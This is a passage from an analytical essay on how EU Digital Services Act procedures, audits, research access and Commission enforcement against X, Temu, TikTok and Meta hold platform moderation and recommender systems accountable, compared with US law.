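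Under Content ID, a critic who wants an independent decision has to risk a strike against her channel. The European procedure carries no such risk. Its first step is to challenge a decision with the operator itself. The Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions this way over two years, and that operators had reversed about 30 percent. Far fewer users then take a dispute to the dispute bodies, which reviewed some 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the operator's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

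That 52 percent is a poor estimate of how often operators are wrong overall, because people mostly pursue cases they expect to win, as with YouTube's disputes. Some rulings also go to the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin that the Oversight Board's trust helped to fund, decides for the user if the operator fails to send it the post. Still, operators had usually had a chance to correct these decisions in their own complaints systems, and outside reviewers reached a different result about half the time. A second look by the same company is therefore a weak safeguard in difficult cases.

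Hidden demotion is harder to contest, since a user first has to find out about it. In 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, discovered that other people could no longer find his X account by searching. X's software had restricted him after he posted about an EU proposal against child sexual abuse material. X at first gave him only general answers. In July 2024 the Amsterdam district court ruled that X had broken its contract with him, a paying subscriber, and had breached the DSA by failing to give specific reasons. In a separate judgment, the court found that X had also broken EU data protection law, which gives people rights to information about decisions software makes about them.

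American users have no general right to an explanation. Texas and Florida tried to create one, and their laws have been in litigation since 2021. A user who sues over a removal usually loses, because Section 230 and the First Amendment protect the operator's decision. So American operators answer mainly to people who can show a serious injury and to state attorneys general who sue on the public's behalf.

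The right to an explanation gives the reporter no say over Plaza's ban, since the DSA mainly regulates procedure, as Ződi and Bódig observed. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a broader version of this objection to the European approach to AI. They argue that power is legitimate only if the people under it have authorised it through their institutions, and that procedural safeguards can't replace that authorisation. They write about software that performs public functions, such as allocating welfare. Their remedy, which includes a constitutional right to refuse, fits a state better than a company. Plaza's users can refuse by leaving, but they then lose their audience.

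### On what evidence

Every operator above the smallest size also sends its statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. Anyone can use its billions of entries to count how often an operator demoted posts, for which category and with how much automation. In nearly all entries, the operator relied on its own terms of service instead of a law.

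The database leaves out the posts themselves. With its higher threshold, Plaza removes 3,995 posts a day for abuse, 995 of them wrongly. An outsider would see 3,995 entries with the same category and wording, and so could spot a sudden change in policy but not a bad classifier. Publishing the posts would solve this, but it would also put everything that operators had removed back online, including people's private pictures.

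Operators must state the main parameters of their ranking in plain language and explain why some matter more than others. Plaza could comply with a sentence saying that it considers how likely users are to react to a post and how recent the post is, without publishing any weights. The largest operators must also offer a feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this option, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made it hard to find and that Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to respect Dutch users' choice.

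TikTok's risk assessment for 2025, examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), shows how little a required document can contain. TikTok acknowledges that its recommendations can narrow what people see and that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm them. But it groups this risk with dangerous challenges, extended use and social comparison under "Online Engagement Risks", and gives the whole category one set of ratings, with medium-high severity, a "likely" probability and medium remaining risk after TikTok's safeguards. A reader can't tell how much of that rating concerns rabbit holes, or whether it is the same for a 14-year-old and an adult.

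The evidence for the safeguards has a similar weakness. TikTok's main tool, which it calls dispersion, is supposed to keep users from seeing a run of similar videos. To support the medium rating, TikTok cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those numbers don't measure dispersion, which works on videos that break no rule. The report does not state how much repetition dispersion allows, and it measures user-operated tools by how many people use them, not by whether they work.

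TikTok apparently had better evidence. Bloomberg reported on an internal review that described a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A company with such a control group can compare what users saw with and without the changes, and a regulator can reasonably ask why its risk assessment cites removals instead.

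Outside auditors are supposed to catch such gaps. The largest operators must pay an independent firm, such as KPMG, EY or Deloitte, to audit them every year. An auditor who gives a negative opinion also recommends corrections, and the operator must make them or justify its refusal. Sekwenz and colleagues argue that an audit's result depends heavily on which posts the auditor looks at. Most researchers can sample only what is still online after moderation.

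The result of an audit at Plaza would depend on which posts the auditor sampled. At the higher threshold, roughly 996,000 posts stay up each day, and 2,000 of them are abusive. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain about two abusive posts and none of the posts that Plaza wrongly removed, so the auditor could truthfully report a clean platform. A sample of 1,000 removed posts would contain about 249 innocent ones, so the auditor would find that about a quarter of the removals were wrong. Sekwenz and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw separate samples for each risk and have people with legal knowledge judge them.

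Critics call an audit that only certifies "audit-washing". Meßmer and Degeling, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, warn that it becomes likely where the law lacks concrete methods. The operator chooses and pays its auditor, and a large accounting firm may hope to sell it other services. The DSA limits this danger by barring auditors that recently did other work for the operator on the audited matters, and by requiring a new auditor after ten years. But an auditor mainly tests whether the operator did what it promised, and there is no accepted standard for how many sad videos are too many.

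The European Commission's case against Meta over fraudulent advertisements suggests that the critics are right at least some of the time. Scammers use AI-generated pictures of public figures to promote false investments, and people in the EU had seen their advertisements billions of times. The Commission announced its preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, and Meta can still contest it. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this problem, yet the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments.

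Researchers offer a check that operators don't pay for. The DSA entitles them to public data, and since October 2025 those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Their requests may fill some gaps in the audit of X's code, though the law does not mention source code. The DSA also doesn't let researchers experiment on everybody's feed.

Operators object that disclosure gives away trade secrets and helps spammers. The law partly accommodates this objection by letting them black out confidential passages in published reports and ask a regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The objection is strongest for exact numbers, such as Plaza's thresholds, but operators can show these to a regulator or a vetted researcher in confidence instead of publishing them. It is weak for the categories a classifier looks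 for, the share of its decisions that reviewers overturn and the reasons for a rule, because none of these reveals how to evade the classifier.

The TikTok investigation suggests that regulators can often assess a platform without seeing its algorithm. Over two and a half years, officials obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Such tests can't show which part of the software fills a feed with sad videos, but showing that it happens may be enough to find that the safeguards don't work.

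Officials also refused to describe their test methods in public, so that platforms could not game them. X gives the same reason for hiding its weights. The argument is fairer from a regulator, because TikTok can inspect the case file and challenge the evidence, while a demoted user has no comparable access. But the public cannot check either the test methods or the weights.

### With what remedy

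The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, impose further penalties for each day of delay, and accept binding promises instead of a fine. It first issues preliminary findings, which work like charges. The company can then read the file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its view. By early December 2026 the best-known cases had got this far:

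| Company | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | Fine of €120 million, December 2025; X has challenged it in court |
| Temu | Assessment of the risk of illegal products | Fine of €200 million, 2026 |
| TikTok | Advertising archive | Closed with binding promises, December 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
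| TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | For You feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Fraudulent advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |

X's fine, the first under the DSA, was for three breaches, which Pingen (2026) sets out in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X's blue checkmark misled users because anyone could buy one without X verifying who they were, which made scams and impersonation easier. Its archive of advertisements was unreliable. Its terms barred researchers from collecting public data on their own, while its official route to the data put obstacles in their way. The fine did not punish X for any post or for how it ranks posts. The last two breaches concerned evidence, because without an archive or data, outsiders could not have found out whether X was handling larger risks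 badly.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X promised better search in the archive, free access to public data for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid them to collect it. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit. The national regulators had judged the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted it anyway and clarified several points that X must observe.

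X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied to support X on 24 September 2026. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of extending its authority to American companies that are not present in its jurisdiction. The Commission answered that it has plenty of evidence and a sovereign right to protect its citizens. The case was still open at the time of that report. The wider investigation into how X handles illegal content and manipulation has run since December 2023, and Vergnolle treats its Grok inquiry as the decisive test. If the Commission can't act effectively against images of child abuse, which hardly anyone defends, she sees little hope that it can act on harms that people dispute.

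The Commission fined Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, over its risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping without examining whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article by Sarah K (2026) for the CCDH. The CCDH campaigns for strict enforcement and calls such cases proof that platforms can't be trusted to assess themselves. That seems a fair reading of the decision, since Temu had not properly assessed its own platform.

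In its For You finding, the Commission wants TikTok to change its ranking, not just its paperwork, by relying more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a large platform's ranking by engagement. TikTok replied that the statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, and that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). A fine could follow in 2027 unless TikTok resolves the matter. Amnesty International supports the Commission on one point of fact. Its researchers found that TikTok kept showing vulnerable users material that normalises self-harm and despair after announcing safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *European Commission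 TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* reports.

American remedies come from individual lawsuits and settlements. A jury can award money to an injured person, which no European fine does, but it decides years after the injury and can't redesign a feed. Settlements can require changes, but European officials said that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama does not go as deep into the recommendation system as their own case.

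American officials have criticised the DSA as censorship. That criticism doesn't fit X's fine, which required X to disclose more and suppressed nobody. It has more force against the For You finding, where a government body objects to a sequence of legal videos. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, said the Commission's earlier finding on addictive design was in effect telling TikTok to make a less attractive app (*TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*). The Commission is also a political body that investigates, charges and fines by itself, and judges are involved only afterwards.

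The Commission replies that the case is not about removing content, and its demand does leave the choice with users, who could still get videos about grief if they asked for them. China's rules, by contrast, require operators to promote what the state likes. The Commission's position is weaker on the legal standard. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and an operator that can't tell how much repetition is too much has a reason to cut more than it needs to. Videos in which people with depression advise each other would be among the easiest to cut, because a classifier for sadness can't reliably separate them from other sad videos, and the people who made them might never notice.

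A more precise rule would reduce that danger, and the Commission has proposed one. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms to recommend content to children based on engagement signals alone. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision. Software can follow a rule like this, but a company could also comply while changing very little. It could add one stated preference to the formula with a weight close to zero, and only someone who could see the weights would know.
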